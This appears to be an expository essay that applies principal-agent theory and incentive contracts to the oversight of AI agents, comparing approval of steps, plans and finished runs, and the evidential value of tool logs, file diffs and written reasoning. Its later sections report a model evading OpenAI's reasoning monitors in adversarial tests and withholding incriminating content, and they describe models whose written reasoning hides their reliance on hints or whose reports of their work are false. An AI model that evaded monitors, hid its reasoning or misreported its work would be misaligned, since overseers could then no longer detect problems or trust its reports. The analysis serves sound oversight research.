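# Behavior-based and outcome-based contracts as models for overseeing AI agents

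## Principals, agents, contracts and approval

Agency theory, a branch of economics and organization studies, deals with the relationship between a principal, the person or body that delegates work and stands to benefit from it, and an agent, who does the work. Arrow's examples in *The Economics of Agency* (1984) include patients and doctors, shareholders and managers, and landlords and sharecroppers. A principal can try to watch what the agent does, or can leave the agent alone and pay by the result, and much of the theory concerns when each makes sense. People who delegate tasks to AI systems now face a similar choice. They can check every action, the plan, or only the finished work.

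### Why delegation goes wrong

In *Agency Theory*, a review that brought economists' models to scholars of organizations, Eisenhardt (1989) describes the agency problem as arising when the principal and agent have conflicting goals and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to verify what the agent is doing. Delegation causes little trouble if the agent wants what the principal wants, or if the principal can see everything the agent does.

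Arrow calls conduct "hidden action" when it affects the result and the principal cannot observe it. He adds that chance must also affect the result. If a given action always led to the same result, the principal could infer the action from the result. A landlord who sees a poor harvest cannot infer that the tenant was lazy, because a dry summer can also cause a poor harvest.

*Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of that year's economics prize, uses car insurance as an example. A driver with full cover has less reason to be careful. Full cover would do no harm if drivers took the same care whether or not they bore the cost of a crash. If the insurer could see every careless act, it could pay for true accidents in full and refuse to pay for recklessness. Insurers make customers pay part of each claim because drivers do become less careful when fully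 covered and the insurer cannot see when they are careless.

Economists call this kind of trouble moral hazard. The phrase comes from fire insurance, which makes owners less careful and can even make arson profitable. Eisenhardt defines moral hazard as the agent's lack of effort, but her example is a research scientist who spends company time on a personal project too complex for management to detect, and who may be working very hard. Arrow thinks the insurance term fits only special cases and prefers "hidden action". A broader definition of moral hazard is more useful here. Hidden action is the agent's unseen conduct, and moral hazard is the problem it creates when the agent's goals differ from the principal's.

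Arrow separates hidden action from hidden information, where the agent knows something that the principal does not. A principal facing hidden information, as patients often do, may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one.

### Salary and commission

Principals have two broad ways to respond, and Eisenhardt's standard illustration is the pay of salespeople. A behavior-based contract rewards the agent for what the principal sees the agent do. This is usually a supervised salary. The salesperson agrees to keep certain hours and treat customers in a certain way, a manager checks, and the pay is the same even in a week with no customers. An outcome-based contract rewards the agent for results. A salesperson on commission earns a share of what they sell, however the sale came about, and earns nothing in a week with no customers.

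A behavior-based contract includes supervision by definition, since a salary that nobody checks on rewards very little beyond staying employed. *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025), a recent restatement of the theory, lists other behavior-based instruments, including detailed compliance rules, activity quotas, procedural audits and compulsory certification. The outcome-based instruments it lists include piece rates, bonuses tied to performance indicators, stock options and profit sharing. Employers often combine the two types, for example by paying a manager a fixed salary plus a bonus.

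"Contract" has a broader meaning here than in law. Eisenhardt describes it as the theory's metaphor for the whole relationship, and Zhang and Papagiannidis include informal understandings about acceptable behavior as well as signed terms. Any arrangement that settles what the agent is accountable for can count.

### Where the theory came from

In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists including Kenneth Arrow and Robert Wilson studied risk sharing, which is how people who cooperate on an uncertain venture should divide the gains and losses when some of them mind risk more than others. According to Eisenhardt, agency theory widened that problem by also allowing the parties to have different goals and different jobs.

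Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) set out the problem in a form that later models kept. The agent chooses an act, *a*, without knowing the random state of the world, θ. The payoff, *w*(*a*, θ), depends on both. Before the agent acts, the two parties agree on a fee that depends only on the payoff. Ross considered letting the fee depend on the act itself, but set the idea aside because the principal could then always write a fee that forces the desired act, and the theory "loses much of its interest". He defended this restriction on the grounds that monitoring agents might be possible in principle but would not be worth the expense. Early mathematical work therefore concentrated on payment by results and treated payment for conduct as a solved problem, provided that someone could observe the conduct.

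The political scientist Barry Mitnick presented an institutional version of the theory at a conference the same year. In *Papers on the Theory of Agency*, he says that he and Ross arrived at the theory independently, and Zhang and Papagiannidis give the same account.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, applied the idea to companies whose managers do not own all the shares. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service that involves delegating some decision-making authority. This authority matters because it lets the agent make decisions that the principal would not. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, any spending by the agent on "bonding" (guarantees of good conduct), and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ somewhat from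 those that would serve the principal best.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the best payment rule when the principal sees only the payoff and the agent dislikes both effort and risk. To give the agent a reason to work, the parties have to share risk less efficiently, which leaves them worse off than if the principal could see the agent's action. Holmstrom also proved that additional information about the action, however imperfect, can improve the contract. This work was a major reason he shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics.

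### Eisenhardt's ten propositions

By the late 1980s the field had two branches. The branch Eisenhardt calls positivist grew from work like Jensen and Meckling's and described the devices that keep managers from serving themselves at the owners' expense. Principal-agent research, the more mathematical line of Ross and Holmstrom, dealt with which contract is most efficient in given circumstances. Eisenhardt drew ten testable propositions from the two branches. Propositions 1 and 2 come from the positivist branch and predict how the agent will behave, while propositions 3 to 10 each match a condition with a type of contract.

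| No. | Condition | What the proposition predicts or favors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract is outcome-based | The agent is more likely to act in the principal's interests |
| 2 | The principal has information to verify the agent's conduct | The agent is more likely to act in the principal's interests |
| 3 | The principal invests in information systems, such as budgets, reporting procedures or extra layers of management | Behavior-based contract |
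| 4 | Outcome uncertainty is high: results vary for reasons the agent does not control | Behavior-based contract |
| 5 | The agent is strongly averse to risk | Behavior-based contract |
| 6 | The principal is strongly averse to risk | Outcome-based contract |
| 7 | Goal conflict is high | Outcome-based contract |
| 8 | Task programmability is high: the principal can specify the right conduct in advance | Behavior-based contract |
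| 9 | Outcome measurability is high: the principal can measure the result cheaply, quickly and fully | Outcome-based contract |
| 10 | The principal and agent have a long relationship | Behavior-based contract |

Propositions 3 to 10 state tendencies, and each also applies in reverse. For instance, low outcome uncertainty favors an outcome-based contract. The propositions start from a simple model that assumes the parties' goals conflict, the outcome is easy to measure, and the agent is more averse to risk than the principal. Several describe what happens when one of these assumptions does not hold.

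The table does not weight its factors, which can favor different contracts for the same task. A task may be easy to specify in advance, which favors a behavior-based contract, and also have an easily measured result, which favors an outcome-based one. In such cases, Eisenhardt compares the cost of measuring behavior with the combined cost of measuring outcomes and making the agent carry the risk. She also points out that studies in the principal-agent branch do not test efficiency itself. They assume that people choose efficiently and check whether firms choose the contract that is efficient according to the theory.

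### What an AI agent does in a run

An AI agent is an AI system, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by using software tools. A person gives it an instruction, and the model generates a command, such as one to open a file or query a database. The surrounding software executes the command and returns the result to the model, which uses it to generate the next command. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or something stops the process. Each command is a step, and the whole sequence from instruction to result is a trajectory. The instruction rarely settles every detail, so the AI agent has the delegated discretion that Jensen and Meckling's definition requires.

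A shop might ask an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database in 20 steps. The agent reads how the old database is organized, creates matching tables in the new one, copies the records, compares the copies with the originals, and so on. One step permanently deletes the original records. Until then, the shop can discard the new database and start again, but afterward it can't recover any record that was lost or garbled in copying.

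The shop is the principal. The overseer is the person who gives approval on the shop's behalf, or another AI system acting for that person. The overseer can approve at three levels.

Under step-level approval, the overseer judges each action, usually before the AI agent carries it out. In the shop's case, the overseer makes 20 separate decisions. One of them is whether to allow the deletion, and the overseer can look at the results of all the earlier steps before deciding.

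Under plan-level approval, the AI agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the overseer accepts or amends the list before work begins. The agent then carries out the plan without asking for further approval. If the plan is to copy a database and then delete the old one, the overseer must decide whether to approve the deletion before anyone can know whether the copy will succeed.

Under trajectory-level approval, the overseer judges the finished run. The overseer can check a real result instead of a promise, for example by looking up some customers in the new database or counting the records. But the old copy no longer exists by then, so an overseer who rejects the work cannot bring the records back.

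These levels only partly match the two kinds of contract. Step-level approval judges conduct, so it is closest to paying a supervised employee a salary. Plan-level approval also judges conduct, but only the conduct that the AI agent has announced. In trajectory-level approval, an overseer who checks only that the new database works is judging an outcome, like an employer who pays commission, while one who reads the full record of the 20 steps is judging behavior after the event.

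Requiring approval beforehand can also stop an action, which a wage cannot do. In this respect it is closer to later work in contract theory. In the mid-1980s Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 prize with Holmstrom, and his collaborators studied contracts that cannot cover what the parties should do in every situation. Such a contract has to specify who decides when the parties disagree, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes allocating decision rights as an alternative to paying for performance. A shop that insists on approving the deletion keeps that decision right and hands over the rest.

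### Three things that "contract" can mean for an AI system

In the sales example, one employment contract covers the pay, the rules and the relationship between the two sides. With an AI system these are separate, and people use the language of contracts and incentives for at least three arrangements, each with its own parties.

The training reward is the score that a developer uses to shape a model before deployment. The model attempts many tasks, the training procedure scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. This fits Arrow's general description of agency problems, in which the principal, here the developer, sets a rule beforehand that turns observations into rewards. The developer can score the individual steps (process supervision) or only the final result (outcome supervision), a choice that parallels the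 one between salary and commission. The score is a performance measure, the quantity on which reward depends, and it may differ from what the developer values. Unlike a commission, which gives a salesperson a reason to act, a training reward changes the model itself.

The permission in use specifies which tools and files the AI agent can reach on a particular job, how much it can spend, and which actions must wait for the overseer's approval. Step-level, plan-level and trajectory-level approval are all forms of it. The shop sets the permission, and the AI agent receives no payment. Such permission fits Jensen and Meckling's definition of monitoring, which includes budget restrictions and operating rules as well as observation.

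The commercial terms are a contract, in the ordinary legal sense, between the shop and the company that supplies the system. The agent in this contract is the company. It might charge a flat monthly fee or charge only for each migration that succeeds, which would effectively be a commission. The terms can also settle who pays if the customer records disappear. Agency theory applies most directly here, because both parties have money to lose and can respond to the prospect of losing it. It is much less clear how far the theory applies to the AI agent itself, which earns nothing.

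The three arrangements can differ on the same job. Suppose the developer trained the model with rewards for final results only, the shop requires approval of every step, and the supplier charges per completed migration. The training reward and the commercial terms are then outcome-based, while the permission in use is behavior-based, so anyone asking which kind of contract the AI agent is working under has to say which arrangement they mean. The same is true of advice drawn from the propositions. "High outcome uncertainty favors a behavior-based contract" could be read as advice to the developer to score the steps in training, to the shop to approve steps during the migration, or to the shop's lawyer not to make the supplier's fee depend on success. Different people make these decisions at different times, and a good argument for one may be a poor argument for the others.

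## When the principal can see what the agent does

In agency theory, if a principal can watch everything the agent does at no cost, the most efficient contract pays for behavior, because, as Eisenhardt explains, behavior is what the principal is buying. A commission would only add risk for the agent. Agents usually mind risk more than principals do, because most people have one job while a large company can spread its money across many projects. An agent who has to bear the risk will want extra pay for it.

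When the principal can see the agent's action, they can use what Holmstrom calls a forcing contract, which pays an agreed wage if the agent takes a named action and imposes a penalty if not. In one of his examples, a repairman services a machine. More effort makes the machine run longer on average, although it may still break down the next day by chance. If the owner can see the effort, the best contract pays a flat 1/4, in the model's units of money, for an effort of 1. If the owner sees only how long the machine runs, the best contract pays 1/16 for a machine that fails at once and more the longer it lasts. The repairman's effort then falls to 1/2, so the machine runs half as long on average, and a combined measure of the two parties' welfare falls by a quarter, from 3/4 to 9/16.

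The flat wage works only if the owner also knows what a good repair looks like. An owner who watches every repair but cannot tell good work from bad has a different problem, which the theory covers under task programmability.

### Buying information or paying for results

Once the action is hidden, a flat wage gives the repairman no reason to make an effort. Eisenhardt describes two options for the principal. One is to buy information about the agent's conduct. If it reveals enough, the principal can again pay for behavior, which is the reasoning behind proposition 3. The other is to pay for results, which gives the agent a reason to work but also makes the agent bear the risk. How much monitoring is worth buying depends on what that risk costs.

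Eisenhardt uses executive pay as an example. A board that knows what its managers are doing can reward them for a well-conceived research project that fails, which it couldn't tell from a foolish one if it saw only the profits.

Proposition 2 claims that information improves the agent's conduct because the agent realizes that deceiving the principal will not work. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) tested this at a telephone marketing firm with 16 sites, where employees earned a base salary and a bonus for exceeding targets. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's trial database, the firm raised the share of calls it audited to 25% at four sites and cut it from 10% to 5% at the rest. A significant fraction of employees behaved as "rational cheaters", who shirk more when the chance of detection falls. Many others did not respond. Whether employees responded was related to how they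 felt the firm treated them in general. Proposition 2 therefore holds for some people but not others, even within one company.

Conlon and Parks (1988) tested proposition 3 in a laboratory. Eisenhardt reports that they ran the experiment over several periods and varied whether the principal could monitor the agent's behavior. Pay depended less on performance when the principal could monitor, as the theory predicts. Because the experimenters decided who could monitor, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of firms, where something else about the business might explain both monitoring and pay. Conlon and Parks also found support for predictions from institutional theory, which holds that organizations often adopt a practice because it is customary.

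A follow-up experiment by Parks and Conlon (1995), reported in *Compensation Contracts*, varied both whether the principal could monitor and how generous the simulated business environment was. In generous conditions, principals who could not monitor again agreed to pay that depended on outcomes, and the agents received a larger share of the joint earnings. In conditions of scarcity, the pattern reversed. Parks and Conlon concluded that the agency model applies when resources are plentiful and fails when they are scarce. This seriously limits proposition 3 as a prediction of what people will negotiate. It weakens the proposition less as advice, since people under pressure may agree to a contract that is inefficient for them.

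### Which signals belong in the contract

A principal can base pay on both results and information about what the agent did. Holmstrom proved that extra information can improve a contract, and that a signal belongs in the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the other signals do not. This condition is now called the informativeness principle.

Call the result *x*, the extra signal *y* and the action *a*. The signal *y* is worthless when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

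*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*)

Here the action affects only the factor *h*, which does not contain *y*, so anyone who already knows *x* learns nothing more about the action from *y*. Statisticians call such an *x* a "sufficient statistic." When the probability does not split this way, some contract that uses *y* can make both parties better off.

Suppose a programming task succeeds 80% of the time after careful work and 50% of the time after careless work. A success is then 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 times as likely if the agent was careful. This likelihood ratio is weak evidence of care. Now suppose the principal can also see a log of whether the agent ran tests, and the log shows tests in 95% of careful runs and 10% of careless ones. A log showing tests has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If the log and the result are independent given whether the agent was careful, the ratios multiply,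 and a success with a log showing tests favors careful work by 15.2 to 1.

| What the principal sees | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, test log | 76% | 5% | Careful, 15.2 to 1 |
| Failure, test log | 19% | 5% | Careful, 3.8 to 1 |
| Success, no test log | 4% | 45% | Careless, 11.25 to 1 |
| Failure, no test log | 1% | 45% | Careless, 45 to 1 |

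A failure with a test log is stronger evidence of careful work (3.8 to 1) than a success alone (1.6 to 1). A principal who pays only for success would punish the agent who failed but kept a test log, and reward a lucky agent who skipped the tests.

The log also makes good incentives cheaper. Suppose careful work takes effort that the agent values at $30. A bonus for success has to be $100, because careful work raises the chance of earning it by only 30 percentage points, and a careful agent still misses it through bad luck one time in five. A bonus for the test log needs to be only a little over $35, because careful work raises the chance of earning it by 85 points, and a careful agent misses it one time in 20. The log bonus gives the same incentive with much less risk. An agent indifferent to risk would accept either scheme if the average pay were equal, which is why Harris and Raviv (1979)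 found no gain from monitoring such an agent.

If the test log were replaced with one that only restated the result, the new log would have no value. For example, the software might print "task succeeded" after every success and never otherwise. After a success, that line would appear whether the agent was careful or careless, so the ratio would stay at 1.6 to 1. A second copy of the test log would likewise add no value to the first.

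Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that success and the test log are independent among agents taking the same level of care. Suppose that careless agents who happen to run the tests always succeed, because the tests catch their mistakes. Success and a test log then occur together in 10% of careless runs instead of 5%, and the combined ratio drops from 15.2 to 7.6. The log is still useful, but multiplying the ratios would have overstated the evidence by a factor of two.

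A useful signal can also be about the agent's circumstances rather than the agent. In an extension of the repairman example, the machine may fail because of a component that he does not look after. If the owner can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the fault was outside his control. Holmstrom makes the same point about farm workers whose crop a natural disaster has destroyed. Real contracts often lack such adjustments. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of chief executives' bonuses, which companies often do not adjust for the performance of other firms in the industry.

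### What the principle leaves open

Holmstrom's result assumes that the signal costs nothing, and it does not measure how valuable a signal is. He does show that a principal can save on monitoring by checking conduct only after a bad result, or only in a random sample of cases, and still get an informative signal. If the check is precise and the penalty is high enough, even rare checks can induce the right action.

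A deeper problem is that a signal may detect some kinds of misconduct but not others. Holmstrom's proof covers an agent who might work slightly less hard than agreed. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, consider agents with other temptations. In one example, an employee can invest in a project within the firm's expertise, shirk, or invest in an unpromising project that suits his own research interests. A record of his hours in the office helps detect shirking, but it has no value if the real temptation is the pet project, because he will be at his desk either way. A targeted audit of where the money went would help with both temptations.

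Chaigneau and colleagues therefore set a stricter requirement than Holmstrom does, that a signal must help distinguish the desired action from every alternative. With that requirement the principle holds again, except in rare cases where several temptations are exactly balanced. In the programming example, the test log is good evidence that the agent wasn't careless, but it doesn't show whether the agent also copied confidential files.

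Holmstrom notes that his principal, knowing the contract and the agent's preferences, can already work out what a rational agent will do. The principal therefore uses the likelihood ratio to set the size of rewards and penalties, not to discover what happened. This does not carry over easily to practice, because someone overseeing an AI agent usually does want to discover what happened. To do that, they have to combine the ratio with a prior estimate of how common careless runs are. If nine runs in ten are careful, a ratio of 15.2 to 1 in favor of careful work leaves very little doubt that the run was careful. If only one run in 100 is careful, the same ratio still leaves it more likely that the run was careless.

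### What the records of an AI agent reveal

The software around an AI agent can keep a far more complete record of its work than most employers have of a person's working day. But some of that record is the agent's own account of what it did, rather than evidence of it, so the overseer can't always judge the agent's conduct directly.

Tool calls are the best evidence of what an AI agent did. The surrounding software can log each command as it runs, so the log does not depend on how the model describes its work. The log's main weakness is that it can miss details, since a single command can launch a program that makes hundreds of changes and may appear as only one line. The agent must also be unable to edit the log, because otherwise the log is in effect the agent's own report.

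Software can also list every file change without relying on the model's description, by comparing the files before and after a run. In the example of the shop moving its customer records, much of this list, such as the new tables, adds little if the shop has already confirmed that the new database is complete. But looking at the new database wouldn't reveal a change somewhere else, such as an altered password file. The informativeness principle therefore suggests that the shop should focus on changes outside the task.

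Most of an AI agent's messages are reports of what it did. Suppose the agent ends 98% of its careful runs and 90% of its careless runs by stating that it compared the copied records with the originals and found no errors. The statement is less than 1.1 times as likely after a careful run as after a careless one, so it is weak evidence of care. The shop learns much more by checking the tool log to see whether a comparison ran. If the log shows none, the false statement is itself strong evidence that the run was careless. Some messages are also actions, however, such as an email to a supplier, whatever it contains.

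Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose joining such records into a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the system's recommendation and decision to the action and its effect. The chain includes an entry each time one AI agent hands work to another. It records the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action separately. This helps the shop, because a model can recommend deleting the old records even if the deletion never happens.

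### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, a practice known as chain of thought. This text is harder to classify. It is more than a report written afterward, because the model generates it on the way to the answer and may depend on it, but it is not a recording of the model's internal computation.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which takes this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, says reasoning can be unfaithful by including reasons that played no part in the answer or by leaving out something that did. Omission is the greater worry for an overseer, because the missing item may be a reason to stop the run.

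A common test of a model's written reasoning puts a hint in the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that invent a derivation for an answer they took from a hint, and others that correct an error internally without changing the written steps.

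Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, but also evidence of "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps writing long after it has reached an answer.

Jia and Mu's own experiment suggests when each happens. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the answer. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8%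 and 57.9%, so the written steps mattered more on the tasks where it was less accurate.

The experiment was limited to small models and artificial errors. A model that recovered may have ignored the altered step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. The researchers used another AI model to tell these apart, but its answers changed drastically with the wording of its instructions. The finding about wrong answers did not depend on that wording. Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring is a problem on both easy and hard tasks, because reasoning carries no signal on easy tasks and errors spread before a monitor can intervene on hard ones. The claim about hard tasks seems too strong for AI agents, because an overseer who must approve an action can read the reasoning first.

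OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that monitorability, or how well an observer can detect problems from a model's output, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. It evaded OpenAI's monitors in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI added that its findings came largely from such adversarial tests, that it had seen no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text, and that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

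A model can therefore behave better while its records become less useful. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a skipped check in 60% of careless runs and, mistakenly, in 1% of careful ones. A mention is then 60 times as likely in a careless run as in a careful one, and the absence of a mention is about 2.5 times as likely in a careful run. If the model becomes more guarded and the 60% falls to 20%, a mention is still strong evidence of carelessness, since it is 20 times as likely in a careless run, but its absence is only about 1.2 times as likely in a careful one. An overseer can still treat an admission as a reason to stop a run, but reasoning with nothing suspicious in it has become a poor reason to approve one. A developer who rewarded models for clean-looking reasoning could weaken the evidence further.

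Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Outside experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were concerned about Astra's reported use of looped Transformers, a design that reruns parts of the network before producing text. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI says that it wants to preserve monitoring of written reasoning and that its results also show the need for other ways to audit a model. Tool logs and file comparisons do not depend on the model's own account of what it is doing, so they would remain useful even if its reasoning became unreadable.

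## Who bears the risk of a bad result

Economists often use a linear model, in which pay rises in a straight line with output, to weigh the cost of monitoring an agent against the cost of making the agent bear risk. The model implies a limit on what a principal should spend on monitoring.

### The linear model

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the standard version. The agent chooses an effort, *e*, that the principal cannot see, and output is effort plus luck:

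*y* = *e* + ε

The luck, ε, follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², which measures how widely results scatter. Pay is a salary, *s*, plus a share, *b*, of output. If *b* is 0, the agent earns only the salary, and if *b* is 1, the agent also keeps all the output. Suppose effort costs the agent *c*·*e*²/2, so doubling the effort quadruples its cost.

The agent also dislikes risk, to a degree *r* that does not depend on how rich the agent is. In this setting a risky wage is worth its average minus *r*/2 times its variance. The average wage is *s* + *be*. Its variance is *b*²σ², because the agent bears only the share *b* of the luck. To the agent, the job is therefore worth

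*s* + *be* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2

One more unit of effort earns the agent *b* and costs it *ce*, so the agent works until *e* = *b*/*c*. The salary doesn't affect effort, since the agent receives it however much it works.

The principal keeps the rest of the output and pays the salary, which leaves (1 − *b*)*e* − *s* on average. When we add the two parties' positions together, the salary cancels out. Replacing *e* with *b*/*c* gives their combined surplus:

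*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2

The three terms are the output, the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk. Both parties want the share that makes this sum largest, because they can use the salary to divide it however they like. A small increase in *b* changes the sum at the rate 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rb*σ². Setting this to zero gives the best share:

*b** = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²)

With that share, the surplus is *b**/(2*c*).

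A principal who could see the effort would do better. They could pay a flat wage for an effort of 1/*c*, the level at which output exceeds the cost of effort by the most. The agent would bear no risk, and the surplus would be 1/(2*c*). If seeing the effort costs *M*, then paying for it is worthwhile only if

*M* < (1 − *b**)/(2*c*)

The table works this out for *c* = 1.

| Agent's risk aversion, *r* | Variance of luck, σ² | Best share, *b** | Effort | Surplus | Most that monitoring is worth |
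|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0 | Any | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

When the variance rises from 0.5 to 2, the agent's share falls from a half to a fifth and monitoring becomes worth more. This is the reasoning behind Eisenhardt's proposition 4, that uncertain outcomes favor a behavior-based contract. Proposition 5, about risk-averse agents, follows because *r* and σ² appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling the agent's risk aversion has the same effect as doubling the variance.

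Most of the loss in the noisier job comes from work the agent doesn't do. The risk costs 0.08, less than the 0.125 in the steadier job, because the agent now bears a much smaller share of the luck. If the principal kept the share at a half, the risk would cost 0.5, while the agent's effort would produce only 0.375 after subtracting the cost of that effort. The two parties would then be better off with no deal.

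A principal can also gain by measuring the result more precisely, without watching the agent. If better measurement cut the variance from 2 to 0.5, the surplus would rise from 0.10 to 0.25, so the improvement would be worth up to 0.15.

Proposition 6 covers a principal who dislikes risk, a case the model so far leaves out. If the principal's risk aversion is *R*, the same steps give the agent a best share of (1 + *Rc*σ²)/(1 + (*r* + *R*)*c*σ²). With *c* = 1, σ² = 0.5 and both parties' risk aversion at 2, the agent's share rises from a half to two thirds. The principal accepts a lower average return in order to bear less risk.

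The limit on *M* is probably too high in some settings, because a straight-line contract is not always the best one. Gibbons describes a contract from Mirrlees (1974) that pays the agent a normal wage unless output falls below a very low hurdle, and a terrible wage if it does. The agent almost always receives the normal wage, so it bears hardly any risk, but it still works hard for fear of the terrible one. A principal who can use such a contract loses less by not monitoring.

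Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) defended linear pay by assuming that the agent acts every day and sees the results so far. Gibbons thinks the most useful lesson of their model is that agents can game a yearly target, since an agent who reaches it in October has no reason to work in November.

### An agent who cannot pay for losses

Mirrlees's contract needs a punishment severe enough to frighten the agent. The last row of the table has a similar requirement. An agent who does not mind risk should keep all the output and pay the principal a fixed fee of up to 0.5, as a tenant farmer pays rent and keeps the harvest. The agent then has a full incentive to work, so the principal gains nothing by watching.

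Yoo and Giannetti's *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* applies this reasoning to a user who wants a developer to put more effort into making an AI system behave ethically but cannot observe that effort. If the developer is indifferent to risk, it can take all the benefits of the system and pay the user a fixed "alignment price", and the result is as good as if the user could observe the effort. This requires that the developer can afford the price even when the benefits turn out to be small.

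Many agents can't pay for bad results. Economists say that an agent has limited liability when there is a limit on how much it can lose. Sappington (1983) and Innes (1990) analyzed contracts for agents who have limited liability and are indifferent to risk. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024), a survey of computer scientists' work on contracts, uses the same assumptions. In its basic model, both parties are indifferent to risk, and payments can go only from the principal to the agent.

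In the programming task from the discussion of test logs, the principal had to offer a $100 bonus for success to make careful work worthwhile. A careful agent succeeds 80% of the time and so earns $80 on average for $30 worth of effort, a gain of $50. An agent with savings could pay the principal that $50 in advance for the chance to do the job, but an agent with no money can't, so it keeps the $50 at the principal's expense.

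Suppose success is worth $300 to the principal. Offering the bonus leaves the principal with $160 on average, while a principal who could see the agent's care would pay $30 for it and keep $210. Monitoring is therefore worth up to $50, even though the agent does not mind risk. If success is worth only $200, the bonus leaves the principal with $80 on average. The principal does better to offer no bonus and accept careless work, which succeeds half the time and brings in $100 on average, even though careful work would add $60 of value for $30 of effort.

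An imperfect signal, such as a test log, recovers most of the loss. With a bonus of about $35 for the log, a careful agent earns about $33.50 on average, only $3.50 more than the effort costs. Harris and Raviv found that monitoring a risk-neutral agent brings no gain, but this holds only if the agent can pay for bad results.

Limited liability also encourages gambling. Suppose the shop from the earlier example pays a supplier $100 if the move to the new database succeeds and nothing if it fails. A cautious method succeeds 70% of the time and leaves the old records intact when it fails. A bold method succeeds 80% of the time but destroys records worth $1,000 when it fails. The supplier expects to earn $80 from the bold method and $70 from the cautious one, so it chooses the bold method, which costs the shop an average of $200 in lost records.

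A larger success fee gives the supplier more reason to choose the less cautious method. With a fee of $100, the supplier prefers the cautious method if it has to pay more than $50 for destroyed records. With a fee of $500, that threshold rises to $250. A principal who raises the reward for success therefore has to raise the penalty for damage, and an agent with limited liability may not be able to pay it.

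Mutual funds provide some evidence that people respond in this way. Gibbons cites two studies, by Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and by Chevalier and Ellison (1997), of how investors' money follows a fund's performance. The relationship was convex, meaning a fund gained more money from investors after a very good year than it lost after a very bad one. This led supposedly conservative funds to take more risk.

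### Do riskier jobs have less pay for results?

If the linear model describes how firms behave, pay should depend less on results in riskier settings. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) gathered the studies that had tested this prediction and counted a relationship only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Agents | Studies | Less outcome pay where risk is higher | More outcome pay where risk is higher | No significant relationship |
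|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchised outlets | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Most of the executive studies compared the volatility of a company's returns with how much of the company its managers owned. The sharecropping studies compared the variability of crop yields or profits with the farmer's share of the crop. The franchising studies examined whether a chain sells an outlet to a local owner, who lives off its profits, or keeps it and pays a manager mostly by salary. Prendergast also found no systematic pattern in studies of sales staff, Japanese subcontractors, timber sales and other settings.

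Prendergast concludes that, even on the most generous reading, there is little evidence for the predicted relationship, particularly since journals may be less likely to publish null results. Outside executive pay, more of the evidence supports the opposite relationship. He accepts that bearing risk makes agents worse off, but thinks another effect often outweighs this, since firms that are unsure what people should be doing give them more discretion and pay them by results.

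One study he cites does support the idea that agents' attitudes to risk matter. Ackerberg and Botticini (2002) looked at farmers' wealth instead of the riskiness of their crops, assuming that wealthier farmers can handle risk more easily. After adjusting for how different farmers end up with different contracts, they found that wealthier farmers were more likely to rent their land for a fixed sum and keep the whole harvest. This fits proposition 5. Limited liability would also predict this result, because a poor farmer may not be able to pay the rent after a bad year.

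These studies show that firms don't generally follow proposition 4. Most of them compare existing contracts, and risky businesses can differ from safe ones in ways researchers don't observe, so the studies can't show that a firm would be wrong to follow the proposition if everything else were equal. But anyone who recommends watching an AI agent's steps simply because its results are noisy is relying on a prediction that has done poorly in studies of people.

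### An AI agent needs no payment for risk

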